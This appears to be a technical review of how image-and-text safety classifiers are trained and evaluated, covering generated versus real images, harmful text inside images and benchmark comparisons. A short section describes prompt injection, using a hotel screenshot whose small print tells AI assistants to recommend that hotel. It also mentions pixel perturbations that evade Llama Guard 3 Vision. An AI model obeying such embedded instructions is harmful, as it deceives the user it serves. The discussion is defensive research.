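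Qraitem and colleagues trained the model in two stages, first on a balanced set of generated images and then on photographs only. The model never sees both sources in the same stage, so it can't learn to tell the classes apart by source. Across three datasets of faces and animals, this improved accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately by up to 20% over earlier methods. The second stage can reintroduce the imbalance in the photographs, so they also combined the method with existing techniques for correcting it.

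The method could suit a guard that only has to classify photographs. If the guard also has to classify generated images, it would need to be tested on them again after the second stage, because it might have lost some of what it learned in the first.

### Pictures that don't match the prompt

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) measured how often image generators draw the harm that a prompt describes. They had a language model rewrite news captions into prompts for five kinds of harm, then gave the prompts to five openly available generators. They turned off the external safety filters, so the filters can't explain why an image lacks the harm described in its prompt. Eight people judged a sample of 1,500 images, 250 for each kind of harm and 250 from the original captions, and each image received at least four votes.

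| Harm in the prompt | Images that showed it |
|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% |
| Sexual content | 47.6% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% |

If a developer took the labels from the prompts, about 11% of the gore labels and 65% of the self-harm labels would be wrong. Labelling the finished images, as Google did, avoids these errors but doesn't replace the missing examples, since 1,000 self-harm prompts would still produce only about 345 images of self-harm. Results also varied widely by generator. FLUX.1-dev produced images of self-harm for 60% of the self-harm prompts, and AbsoluteReality for 4%.

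Some harms are hard to see in any picture. *ShieldCLIP* gives the example of a caption about fraud that produces an ordinary office scene. A classifier trained on such scenes labeled "unsafe" could start flagging photographs of offices.

The images that do show the requested harm can also look less realistic than harmless ones. Annotators rated 63.3% of FLUX.1-dev's safe images as clearly realistic, but only 30.9% of its harmful ones. Even if half of the generated images were harmless, a classifier could therefore learn to treat an artificial look as a sign of harm, which would not help it classify photographs. The difference was statistically significant only for FLUX.1-dev, so developers would need to check for it in their own generator's images.

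### Scenes the generator rarely draws

About 72% of the images generated from self-harm prompts showed violence, roughly twice the share that showed self-harm. A classifier trained mainly on such images as examples of self-harm could learn to detect blood. It might then miss a photograph of someone holding a handful of pills.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, study missing scenes mathematically. They assume that a picture would have the same label whether it was real or generated. Under that assumption, a classifier that learns from enough generated images will also work on real ones, provided the generated images cover every kind of real image and no kind is too rare among them.

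The guarantee fails for real images that the generator doesn't cover. Suppose that perfect classification is possible and that the generated images cover none of the real ones. For any small number ε, a sufficiently flexible type of model then includes a classifier with these error rates:

- error on generated images ≤ ε
- error on real images ≥ 1 − ε

With ε at 0.01, the classifier would be at least 99% accurate on generated images and at most 1% accurate on real ones. This can happen even if the two sets are very close by a standard mathematical measure. Testing on more generated images wouldn't reveal the problem, because the classifier is accurate on them.

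The researchers then used four image generators to make 32,200 counterparts of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They deliberately built a classifier with an error rate of at most 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25% on the real ones. But among classifiers trained in the ordinary way, those that did better on generated images also tended to do better on real ones. So a classifier can do well on generated images and fail almost completely on real ones, but this doesn't seem to be typical.

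The mathematics also suggests that rare scenes may require many generated images. If the share of each kind of image among real photographs is at most a fixed multiple of its share among the generated ones, the upper limit on the extra error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training images, so halving the limit takes 16 times as many. Under a weaker condition, which allows some scenes to be much rarer among the generated images, the limit can shrink with only the eighth root, and halving it takes 256 times as many. Both figures assume that the model can represent the correct answer. They are based on what Odunlami and colleagues can guarantee, so ordinary training may need far fewer images.

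A classifier is safer if its answers can't change abruptly between similar images. What it learns from a generated image then also applies to similar photographs, and the main risk comes from photographs unlike any of the generated images.

### Natural and generated images in UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight classifiers on natural and generated images. The researchers searched for 158 keywords related to 11 kinds of harm, taking natural images from the web dataset LAION-5B and generated ones from Lexica, a gallery of pictures that users had made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the results. After removing images they couldn't classify, they had 5,060 natural images, about 36% of them unsafe, and 5,086 generated ones, about 44% of them unsafe.

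The labels are not very certain, since the annotators agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47). The generated images also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer generators may produce images that look more like photographs.

The table gives F1 scores for the two most relevant categories. A dash means that the classifier doesn't cover the category.

| Classifier | Training images | Sexual, natural | Sexual, generated | Violence, natural | Violence, generated |
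|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Natural | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| NudeNet | Natural | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| Q16 | Natural | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

MultiHeaded is the most relevant classifier because its developers trained it only on generated images. It did much worse on natural images of violence than on generated ones, and somewhat worse on natural sexual images than on generated ones. The three classifiers in the table that were trained on natural images did worse on generated ones, which fits the idea that classifiers do best on the kind of image they were trained on.

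But LLaVA, a general vision-language model, also scored higher on the generated images. Its F1 for violence was 0.219 higher on them, compared with 0.286 higher for MultiHeaded, and its difference for sexual content was larger than MultiHeaded's. Much of MultiHeaded's gap may therefore come from the test images. The generated ones may have been easier to judge, or more of them may have been harmful, which tends to raise F1. MultiHeaded's dataset also has only 800 images, so training on a larger and more varied set of generated images might have worked better on photographs.

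Other categories have exceptions too. Q16 was trained on natural images but scored higher on generated images for shocking content, at 0.836 against 0.630. MultiHeaded scored higher on natural images for hate, though both scores were low.

Qu and colleagues examined the classifiers' mistakes to find the cause and saw that the generated images often had an artistic style or combined several pictures in a grid. To test this, they turned photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly into oil paintings and grids. Across 17 original photographs and 153 altered versions, accuracy generally fell as the painting effect became stronger or the grid larger. The test is small, but it changes the style while keeping the content the same. It also suggests that part of the difficulty has little to do with image generation, since people can make paintings and grids without a generator.

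### Training on both sources

Qu and colleagues then trained their own classifiers, called PerspectiveVision, on 80% of the UnsafeBench images, drawn from both sources. They tried three training methods and also tested the classifiers on other datasets. The table shows F1 on the remaining UnsafeBench images, on the photographs in SMID (a research collection of morally positive and negative images) and on MultiHeaded's generated images.

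| Classifier | UnsafeBench | SMID, natural | MultiHeaded, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, fine-tuned | 0.844 | 0.557 | 0.675 |
| CLIP, prompt learning | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.500 |
| CLIP, linear probing | 0.859 | 0.365 | 0.654 |
| GPT-4V, for comparison | 0.717 | 0.532 | 0.577 |

Qu and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned LLaVA's lead on MultiHeaded's images to the many generated images in its training set. That's plausible, but they didn't train a version on natural images alone, so they can't confirm it. The three PerspectiveVision versions learned from the same dataset, yet their scores on SMID range from 0.365 to 0.623, so the base model and training method can also make a large difference on photographs. Linear probing, which trains only a small layer on top of CLIP, had the best score on UnsafeBench and the worst on SMID, so a high score on familiar images was a poor predictor of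 performance on new photographs.

Google's tests of ShieldGemma 2, including the one without borderline images, don't settle the question either. Google's own test images were all generated, and *ShieldGemma 2* doesn't give separate results for the natural images among the 603 relabelled ones from UnsafeBench. ShieldGemma 2's F1 for sexual content was 0.886 on Google's images and 0.642 on the UnsafeBench images. The base model, Gemma 3, fell further, from 0.825 to 0.504, and the other two models also scored lower on UnsafeBench. Google's training therefore doesn't seem to have made the drop worse, but we can't tell how much of the drop came from photographs.

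### The 2026 comparison with human judgements

Giakoumoglou and colleagues also compared three moderation tools with the human votes on their 1,500 generated images. They call Google's model "ShieldGemma", but they must have used ShieldGemma 2, because they cite its paper and the original model accepts only text. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5 for the two kinds of harm that most closely match ShieldGemma 2's policies.

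| Tool | Sexual, precision | Sexual, recall | Violence, precision | Violence, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 10.0% | 20.1% | 59.3% | 37.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 98.2% | 30.4% | 93.4% | 68.6% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 64.7% | 70.7% | 93.7% | 63.4% |

ShieldGemma 2's result for sexual content is surprisingly poor. About 12% of the images were sexual, so flagging images at random would have given a precision of about 12%, slightly better than ShieldGemma 2's. The threshold doesn't explain this, because the model did not tend to score sexual images higher than harmless ones. Google's policy covers only explicit content, while the annotators also counted partial nudity and suggestive poses, but the results were almost the same when the researchers treated mild cases as safe. Google trained the model specifically to detect sexual content, so explanations such as image style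 seem insufficient for a score this low. There may have been a problem with how the researchers ran the model.

The result for violence is easier to believe. ShieldGemma 2 scored violent images higher than harmless ones 79% of the time, but it missed 63% of the violent images at the threshold used. Google made the model's training images with Imagen, while the test images came from versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX. Training on one generator's images may therefore not be enough even for images from other generators.

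Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the tools struggled because their developers had probably trained them mainly on real images. That can't be the whole explanation for ShieldGemma 2, since at least a fifth of its training images were generated. The researchers also didn't run the tools on comparable photographs, so their results don't show whether the tools would have done better on real images.

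### Mixed sources or photographs only?

Research on ordinary images gives some support for mixing real and generated images in training. Odunlami and colleagues cite earlier work in which generated images improved the classification of ImageNet photographs. But *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that a classifier can learn signs of an image's source instead of signs of a tumour, and that this risk grows with the share of generated images. In that study, adding generated scans could blur the boundary between classes for a simple classifier that used fixed image features. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, tested different mixtures of real and generated images on CIFAKE, a dataset of everyday objects and animals. A similar experiment on harmful images would show whether any share of generated images helps and at what point adding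 more makes the classifier worse.

Using only photographs largely avoids the source problem, because an image's source can't predict its label if every image comes from the same source. This makes NVIDIA's preference for photographs reasonable for a guard that mostly judges conversations about users' pictures. But the guard then gets little training on generated images, and the operator of a public chatbot can't reliably keep those out, as with Meta's restriction.

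The case for mixing generated images with photographs is much stronger if the guard has to screen an image generator's output, or if a harm is so rare that the developer can't find enough photographs of it. The developer should then add harmless generated images of the same subjects, use more than one generator, and include as many harmful photographs as possible. The most important check is to test the guard on photographs alone, both harmful and harmless, because a guard that has learned to recognise the generator could still do well on a mixed test.

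## How do training sets cover harmful text placed inside images?

Published accounts describe little training aimed at harmful text inside images. NVIDIA comes closest, with pictures of text on plain backgrounds and a set of harmless documents, but it doesn't say how many of its images contain harmful writing. Google excludes captions that change a picture's meaning from ShieldGemma 2's scope, and Meta describes no training examples of harmful text in images. Research groups have trained guards on memes and on pictures that become harmful when paired with a typed message, but those examples differ from a harmful request written in the picture.

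### Four cases

Harmful text can reach an assistant through an image in at least three ways. A closely related fourth case involves a typed message. A classifier has to read different parts of the input in each case.

In a written request, the user puts a harmful question in the picture instead of typing it. For example, a user might photograph a handwritten question about breaking into a neighbour's house and type "Can you help with this?" The typed message is harmless on its own and the picture shows only a sheet of paper, so the classifier has to read the note and connect it to the message.

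In a captioned picture such as a meme, the words and the picture create the harm together. The caption "They'll be gone by summer" is a joke on a photograph of snowmen but a threat on a photograph of a refugee family. A classifier that uses only the caption or only the picture can't tell the joke from the threat.

A picture and a typed message can also be harmless separately but harmful together. *ShieldVLM* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset and a guard model for this problem. One of its examples is telling jokes at a moment of mourning. If the message mentions the jokes and the picture shows the mourners, the classifier needs both to recognize the harm, but it doesn't have to read any text in the picture.

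An embedded instruction is text in an image that is addressed to the model. For example, a user might send a screenshot of a hotel's website and ask whether the price is fair, when the page contains small print instructing AI assistants to recommend this hotel over all others. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The classifier has to determine who wrote the small print and whether it conflicts with what the user wants, because the text itself isn't violent, sexual or illegal.

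| Case | Writing in the picture | Rest of the picture | Typed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written request | Needed | Rarely needed | Needed, to see what the user wants done with the writing |
| Captioned picture | Needed | Needed | Needed if the user asks about the picture, for instance to report it |
| Harmful combination | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Embedded instruction | Needed | Sometimes needed, to see where the writing comes from | Needed, to compare with the instruction |

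Response classification offers some protection when the classifier can't read the text in an image. If the assistant answers the handwritten question with a plan for the burglary, the harmful content is now in ordinary text, and Llama Guard 3 Vision classifies responses much better than prompts. Response classification works less well against embedded instructions, because the resulting hotel recommendation looks like a normal answer.

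### Turning labelled text into images

A developer who has labelled text requests can easily turn them into image examples. Software draws each request as a picture, replaces the typed request with a short neutral message, and keeps the original label. This requires no image generator and, in principle, no new annotation. Drawing 10,000 labelled requests in five layouts each produces 50,000 images.

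The images still contain only 10,000 different requests. All five versions of a request should go into the same set, either training or test, because a classifier trained on one version could recognise the wording of another in the test.

The layouts need to vary in font, size, colour, language and background. Some should look like slides, phone screenshots or photographed pages. If every harmful request appears in black letters on a white square, the classifier may learn to recognise the white square and miss the same request on a crumpled receipt.

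The training set also needs images of harmless text, or the classifier will treat text itself as a sign of harm. Photographs of street signs aren't enough. Suppose a training set contains 8,000 harmful requests rendered by software and 2,000 photographs of harmless street signs. A classifier could label all 10,000 images correctly by distinguishing rendered text from photographs, without using the meaning of the text. The developer can prevent this by rendering harmless requests with the same software and in the same layouts.

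Real forms, slides, signs and screenshots are still useful, because they show the classifier what people normally send. The best ones contain alarming words in a harmless context, such as a poison warning on a bottle, a suicide helpline poster or a history slide about a massacre. Some harmful text should also appear in forms and slides, or the classifier could learn that anything that looks like office work is safe.

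Captioned pictures need a different method, because neither the words nor the picture determines the label by itself. Hateful Memes, a 2020 dataset from Facebook, pairs many of its hateful memes with a harmless version that has a different picture or caption. In the earlier example, the training set would contain the same caption over both the snowmen and the family, so the classifier couldn't rely on the caption alone.

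### When the label doesn't carry over

Drawing text as a picture can make its label wrong, most simply when the text becomes unreadable. Chi and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 Vision rescales each image into four chunks of 560 × 560 pixels. If the chunks form a square, the classifier receives an image 1,120 pixels wide. A screenshot twice that width shrinks by half, so letters 12 pixels high become 6. Training on an illegible request labelled "unsafe" teaches the classifier to flag blurry text.

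The developer should therefore check that the text is legible at the size the classifier receives, and leave out examples where it isn't. Those examples are still worth recording, because if the assistant accepts larger images than the classifier, it may be able to read a request that the classifier can't.

Long text can also run off the edge of the image. If this cuts off the harmful sentence at the end, the remaining text may be harmless.

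Moving text into an image can also change the user's purpose. "I know where you live and I'm coming tonight" is a threat when someone types it to another person, but it is evidence in a screenshot sent with the message "How do I report this to the police?" The victim's request is safe, but a procedure that automatically copies the text's old label would mark it as unsafe.

The background image can also change whether a caption is harmful. The snowman caption would probably be labeled "safe" in a text dataset, and it would usually stay safe when drawn over a random photograph. But over some photographs it would become a threat while still carrying that label. Plain backgrounds avoid this problem but make the examples less varied.

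A text policy and an image policy may prohibit different content. ShieldGemma 2's policy on sexual content prohibits images that depict explicit sexual acts. A page from an erotic novel describes such acts, but it is debatable whether a photograph of the page depicts them. A developer who gave the photograph the page's label from a text dataset could contradict the image policy.

As with generated images, the solution is to label the finished example. A vision-language model can label the picture and typed message together. This takes more work than copying the original label, but a person only has to check the examples where the two labels differ.

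### What developers disclose

None of the developers below reports converting labelled text into images in this way. The table shows what they report about the first three cases.

| Guard | Written requests | Captioned pictures | Pictures with typed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | Not mentioned | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision and Llama Guard 4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
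| NVIDIA's classifier | Text on plain backgrounds, with no count | Not mentioned | Yes |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Not mentioned | Hateful memes | Yes |
| ProGuard | Not mentioned | Possibly some inherited memes | Yes, 30,000 examples |
| ShieldVLM | Not mentioned | At most 33 pairs from a meme dataset | Yes, 4,238 examples |

When a picture is paired with a typed message, the message alone may be harmful, rather than the combination. A training set may also contain examples of text inside images that its developer doesn't mention, since a large collection of web images will include posters, screenshots and memes whether or not the developer looked for them.

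### Written requests at NVIDIA and Meta

Singh and colleagues don't say how many of NVIDIA's pictures of text on a plain background contain harmful writing, or whether annotators found or made them. The plain backgrounds suggest that at least some were made by rendering text as images, as in the method above.

NVIDIA's training set includes harmless documents, charts and diagrams alongside the harmful text. If the harmful text is mostly on plain backgrounds and the harmless text is mostly in documents, the classifier could learn to rely on layout and might miss a harmful request in the middle of a form. NVIDIA's published results don't test this directly, but they do show the opposite error. Documents are the main source of false positives, even after NVIDIA added harmless ones.

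Translation probably leaves another gap. NVIDIA translated its annotated English examples into the other languages, but Singh and colleagues don't mention redrawing the text in the images. If NVIDIA didn't redraw it, an example with a Thai message would still have English writing in the picture. The classifier would then have been trained on typed Thai but on little Thai text inside images.

NVIDIA also generated jailbreaks, some of which may involve text in images. Singh and colleagues cite research on harmful intent hidden in visual prompts, but they don't break down their synthetic examples by where the harmful text appears. The classifier accepts only one image at a time, and NVIDIA puts multi-page documents outside its scope. If an operator sends only the first page of a file, the text on later pages goes unchecked.

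Meta could have used this method on the labelled conversations to which it attached dummy images. Drawing some of the conversations' words in those images would have given Llama Guard 3 Vision practice at reading harmful requests. Chi and colleagues don't say whether Meta considered this.

Meta doesn't say whether the data added for Llama Guard 4 includes images with harmful text in them, though some of the multi-image examples could include screenshots or documents.

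### Captioned pictures

*ShieldGemma 2* explains that overlaid text can make a visually harmless image unsafe, and it places harm from this interplay outside the scope of Google's model. This exclusion covers the caption over the refugee family, but it doesn't clearly cover a page of bomb-making instructions, where the words are harmful on their own.

Google's policy on dangerous content lists "instructions for suicide" as an example, which an image would normally convey through writing or diagrams. Google therefore seems to expect its classifier to have some ability to read. But it reports no training examples selected for their writing and no separate test on such images, so an operator can't tell how far to rely on that ability.

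GuardReasoner-VL has the clearest training data for captioned pictures. Liu and colleagues put the hateful memes and hateful political memes in their images-only data, so the guard has to read the caption from the picture itself. The images-only data has 13,267 examples, about 11% of the training set, but some of these have no captions, so memes make up a smaller share.

Liu and colleagues used a version of Hateful Memes that VLGuard's developers had processed, but Liu and colleagues don't say whether that version kept the harmless counterparts to the hateful memes. Without those counterparts, the guard could learn to flag memes just because they contain certain words or groups of people. It might flag a harmless meme about a religious holiday because most memes about that religion in its training data were hateful.

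*ProGuard* took some of its image-only data from GuardReasoner-VL's collection, so its data may include some of these memes, though the paper doesn't give a number.

Even good training on memes might not transfer to written requests. A meme usually has a short caption in large letters, while a written request may fill a page. The classifier also usually has to judge a meme by what it expresses about its subject, but a written request by what the assistant would do if it complied.

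### Harmful combinations in ShieldVLM

Cui and colleagues made most of their examples by splitting a harmful scenario between text and an image. They used GPT-4o to list scenarios for seven kinds of harm and to write a text and an image description for each scenario, with instructions to keep both harmless. They then generated the images with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

GPT-4o then checked the text and the picture separately and rewrote any part that was harmful by itself. If both parts passed, it checked whether together they still conveyed the original scenario. The process repeated until the pair passed or reached the maximum number of attempts. Professional annotators, who were the researchers and their colleagues, reviewed the pairs and corrected those that didn't meet the requirements.

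The dataset has 2,100 harmful pairs. Half are statements that someone might post on social media, and half are prompts for an assistant. Up to 626 pairs came from four existing datasets, so at least 1,474, or about 70%, came from the team's own process.

Some pairs require more knowledge to classify than others. For a joke at a moment of mourning, the classifier only has to combine the two parts directly. Other pairs depend on a symbol or on cultural knowledge. For instance, bringing chrysanthemums to a wedding is offensive in cultures that associate the flowers with mourning. Cui and colleagues found that most models had more difficulty with the pairs that depend on symbols or cultural knowledge.

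One of the quality checks may have removed some of the hardest examples. The team gave GPT-4o each pair with its risk category and asked it to explain the harm. If GPT-4o described the pair as safe, an annotator revised it. This catches unclear examples, but it also favours harms that GPT-4o can recognise. If a pair depended on a local custom that GPT-4o did not recognise, an annotator would probably have revised it until the harm was more obvious.

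ShieldVLM's training set contains 2,119 unsafe examples from this work and 2,119 safe ones. Of these 4,238 examples, 878 are conversations for which GPT-4o wrote the responses and people labelled the result. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for each example, first considering the text and picture separately, then their likely consequences together, and finally whether the combination posed a risk. A classifier has to follow the same steps to handle a harmful combination.

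For statements, the classifier could get most of the training labels right just by telling generated images from photographs. The safe statements came from COCO, the collection of captioned photographs that the ShieldCLIP team also used, while at least 1,017 of the 1,050 unsafe statements came from the process that used Stable Diffusion.

Cui and colleagues got results consistent with this concern when they trained a version that gave only a verdict, without an explanation. Average accuracy fell only slightly on their own test set, from 85.0% to 84.2%, but fell from 89.2% to 83.7% on other datasets. They suggest that this version had learned superficial patterns. They don't say which, but the source of the image could be one.

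The team could have reduced the problem by pairing some of the Stable Diffusion pictures with harmless text. The picture of mourners could appear once with the jokes and once with a message of condolence. The same generated picture would then have both labels, and only the combination of picture and text would distinguish the harmful example from the harmless one.

The typed text also makes ShieldVLM's training less useful for teaching the classifier to read words in images, because the classifier receives the words as a separate input and never has to find them in the picture. A developer could make memes by drawing each statement over its picture. The label would usually still apply, since a viewer would see both parts, provided that the words were legible and didn't cover the important part of the picture.

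### Other sources of combinations

*ProGuard* has far more image-text pairs than ShieldVLM, but it doesn't report how many of the unsafe pairs combine an image and a request that are each harmless alone. If the typed requests in its unsafe pairs are openly harmful, the guard can label those pairs correctly without using the images.

Liu and colleagues describe merged examples as a fifth of the 12,000 examples in GuardReasoner-VL's final training stage, which would be about 2,400. Two harmless examples keep their harmless label when merged, so merging adds no new harmful combinations.

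*GuardReasoner-Omni* lists VLSBench among its training sources. Cui and colleagues took 430 of their prompts from VLSBench and kept only pairs whose parts GPT-4o rated harmless on their own. GuardReasoner-Omni was therefore probably trained on some pairs that are harmful only in combination, though its developers don't count them.

Meta and NVIDIA may also have many examples whose label depends on the picture, since people wrote questions about specific pictures for both companies. Neither company reports how common these examples are.

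### Embedded instructions and Llama Prompt Guard 2

None of the guards in the table is described as having trained on images that contain instructions to the model. This is partly because of their policies. Llama Guard 4's 14 categories cover harms such as violent crime, hate and false information about elections, so an instruction to recommend a particular hotel doesn't violate any of them. NVIDIA's 24 default categories don't name prompt injection either, although an operator can supply a custom policy.

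Ordinary safety labels also help little here. "Translate everything below into French" is a legitimate instruction if the user wrote it on a slide, but suspicious in a stranger's email. A training example would need to show who wrote the text and what the user asked for, and the developer would have to label any conflict between the text and the request.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that GuardReasoner-VL may do poorly on indirect attacks in the environment of a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates a computer for the user. Embedded instructions are a particular risk for such an agent because it constantly receives screenshots of pages that other people wrote.

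Meta warns that prompt injection could bypass Llama Guard 4 and directs developers to a separate tool, Llama Prompt Guard 2. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the tool detects prompt injection and jailbreaks and was trained on a large corpus of known attacks. Meta trained the larger of the two versions on attacks in English and other languages, and recommends the smaller one for developers who need only English and have limited computing power.

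The tool doesn't read images. Meta's download page for the larger version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, classifies it as a text-classification model based on DeBERTa, which processes only text. Documentation from Groq, a company that hosts AI models, also lists text as the only input (*Prompt Guard 2 86M*). An operator who follows Meta's advice can check typed messages, but the tool wouldn't see the instruction on the hotel's website unless something first turned the screenshot into text.

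### Extracting the text instead

An operator can extract the text from each image and send it to a text classifier. Optical character recognition works for clear print, and a vision-language model can read messier images. This lets the operator use existing text classifiers, which have far more training data than most vision guards. The operator can also send the extracted text to Llama Prompt Guard 2.

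Extracting the text works best for written requests. Once the software has transcribed the handwritten question about the burglary, a text classifier can classify it like any typed question. Extraction also makes errors easier to diagnose, because the operator can compare the transcript with the picture to see whether the transcription or the classification failed.

However, both steps have to work. If the software recovers the harmful wording from 90% of written requests and the text classifier flags 85% of those, the system catches 76.5%. Handwriting, decorative fonts, low contrast and less common languages would probably lower the recovery rate. A vision guard can also fail to read such text, but it may still detect signs of harm in the rest of the picture.

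Text extraction is much weaker for captioned pictures. The snowman and refugee memes, for example, have identical transcripts. When the harm comes from combining a prompt with a picture, extraction often adds nothing because the picture may contain no writing. The text classifier would receive only "how do I buy this" and could not distinguish a question about a bicycle from one about a weapon.

A transcript also omits the layout. In a screenshot of a chat, the position of each message shows who sent it, and without it, it can be hard to tell a victim's words from an abuser's threats. A red line through a sentence may mean the writer rejects it, but the software may transcribe the sentence as if the line weren't there. *GuardReasoner-Omni* raises a similar objection to moderating speech through transcripts, which lose a hostile tone, urgency and background sounds.

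The operator can recover some of this by having a vision-language model describe the picture as well as transcribe its text, then giving both to the text classifier with the user's message. The description of the meme would mention either snowmen or a family. But the model writes the description before anyone knows which detail matters, so it may mention a table of flowers at a wedding and leave out that they are chrysanthemums.

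It is better to run text extraction alongside a vision guard, because each catches cases the other tends to miss. Chi and colleagues recommend adding text-only safeguards to image-based classification for a different reason. They found that small changes to an image's pixels could make Llama Guard 3 Vision miss harmful prompts. Changes designed to fool that classifier may not affect separate text extraction software.

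The operator should give the text classifier both the words from the image and what the user typed, and label which is which. Without that context, the classifier could treat a threatening letter as the user's own words and block a person who only wanted help answering it.

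## How well do these classifiers score, and what do the tests cover?

These classifiers' scores vary too much between tests for a single figure to summarize any of them. Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 92% of harmful responses in one of Meta's tests and about 31% in another. ShieldGemma 2 did well on images from Google's pipeline, and NVIDIA's classifier scored highest in the company's own comparison. None of the three companies reports a separate score for harmful text inside images.

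### Meta's two tests of the same model

Chi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision on an in-house test set in 2024. When Meta released Llama Guard 4 in 2025, it compared the two models in house. On responses to prompts with one image, Meta reports a recall of 41% and an F1 of 38% for Llama Guard 4, gains of 10 and 8 points over the older model, which therefore scored about 31% and 30%.

| Model and test | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
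|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, 2024 | 91.6% | 1.6% | 93.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, 2025 | about 31% | about 9% | about 30% |
| Llama Guard 4, 2025 | 41% | 9% | 38% |

All three rows are for response classification, so the gap isn't the usual difference between prompts and responses.

A smaller share of harmful items in the 2025 test would lower precision and F1 but not recall. In the next table, recall and the false positive rate stay at their 2024 values, and only the share of harmful responses changes.

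| Share of responses that are harmful | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91.6% | 96% | 0.94 |
| 11% | 91.6% | 88% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 91.6% | 37% | 0.52 |
| 0.4% | 91.6% | 19% | 0.31 |

The 2024 scores imply that about 30% of the responses in that test were harmful. The same calculation gives about 11% for the 2025 test, but this estimate is rough because Meta averaged those scores over categories. A drop from 30% to 11% would by itself have lowered F1 only from 0.94 to 0.90. For a smaller share of harmful responses alone to lower F1 to about 0.3, only about one response in 250 could be harmful, and the model would still catch 91.6% of the harmful ones.

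The model's false positive rate also rose from 1.6% to about 9%. It would have fallen if the model had simply become less likely to flag content.

Meta gave its 13 hazard categories equal weight in 2025, so categories where the model does badly count as much as the rest. This probably explains only a small part of the fall in F1 from 2024. The 2024 category scores published by Chi and colleagues have a simple average of 0.88, and even the lowest, 0.698 for child sexual exploitation, is more than twice the model's overall F1 in 2025.

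The most likely explanation is that the harmful responses in the 2025 test were harder to recognise, or that Meta labelled them differently. For example, the 2024 test may have closely resembled the training data and the 2025 test included subtler responses. Meta doesn't explain the difference, and neither test set is public, so outsiders can't check.

Meta also tested both models on prompts with several images. Llama Guard 4 caught 61% of the harmful responses and Llama Guard 3 Vision about 41%. Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts only one image, so Meta gave it just the last one, yet it still did better than on single-image prompts, where it caught about 31%. The multi-image examples were therefore probably easier, perhaps because more of the responses were openly harmful. Llama Guard 4's higher score on them than on single-image prompts isn't evidence that it handles several images better than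 one.

### ShieldGemma 2 on Google's own images

Google tested ShieldGemma 2 on about 500 generated images per policy. The *ShieldGemma 2* paper compares the model with three others, all using Google's policies. The table gives their F1 scores, and the last column shows the score a classifier would get by flagging every image.

| Policy | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard | Flagging everything |
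|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.6 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 56 |
| Dangerous content | 93.7 | 84.2 | 91.0 | 85.8 | 80 |
| Violence | 85.0 | 80.1 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 48 |

The last column matters most for dangerous content. About 67% of those test images violated the policy, so a classifier could score 80 by flagging every image. Google also ran LlavaGuard with LlavaGuard's own policies, and for dangerous content it had a recall of 100% and a precision of 67%, the same as if it had flagged them all.

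For violence, GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard caught every harmful image, but judging by their precision, they also flagged about 70% of the harmless ones.

Gemma 3 is the most informative comparison because Google built ShieldGemma 2 from it. Google's training raised scores by 6.1 points for sexual content, 9.5 for dangerous content and 4.9 for violence. The comparison is reasonably fair because Google chose the best threshold for both models. It did not do this for the other two models.

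These scores apply to images made by the same pipeline that produced part of the training set. The test is also fairly small, with about 160 violent images, so chance alone could move the 90% recall for violence by about five points in either direction. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' test, which used other image generators, ShieldGemma 2 caught only 37% of violent images.

Google's second test used the 603 relabelled UnsafeBench images. On sexual content, ShieldGemma 2 had the highest F1, at 64.2, ahead of GPT-4o mini at 57.1. For the other two policies, which had few harmful images, Google reported the share of harmless images that each model did not flag.

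| Policy | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 88.7% | 93.8% | 92.3% | 68.6% |
| Violence | 95.9% | 57.3% | 62.5% | 40.1% |

A classifier that never flagged anything would score 100% on this measure, so the score needs to be read alongside recall. For dangerous content, Google reports a recall of 100% for ShieldGemma 2 and 80% for both Gemma 3 and GPT-4o mini. The test may have contained only five dangerous images, since finding four of them would give a recall of 80%. In that case, ShieldGemma 2 found just one more than each of the other models. Google doesn't report recall for violence.

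### NVIDIA's comparison

In August 2026, Singh and colleagues published F1 scores for prompt classification on two public benchmarks. They ranked their own model, Nemotron 3.5, first on both.

| Benchmark | Nemotron 3.5 | Gemma 3 4B | Llama Guard 4 | Llama Guard 3 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

NVIDIA built its classifier by training Gemma 3 4B, which raised the model's score by 0.15 on VLGuard and 0.11 on MM-SafetyBench. Before that training, Gemma 3 beat Llama Guard 4 on VLGuard and nearly matched it on MM-SafetyBench, although it is a general model a third of the size.

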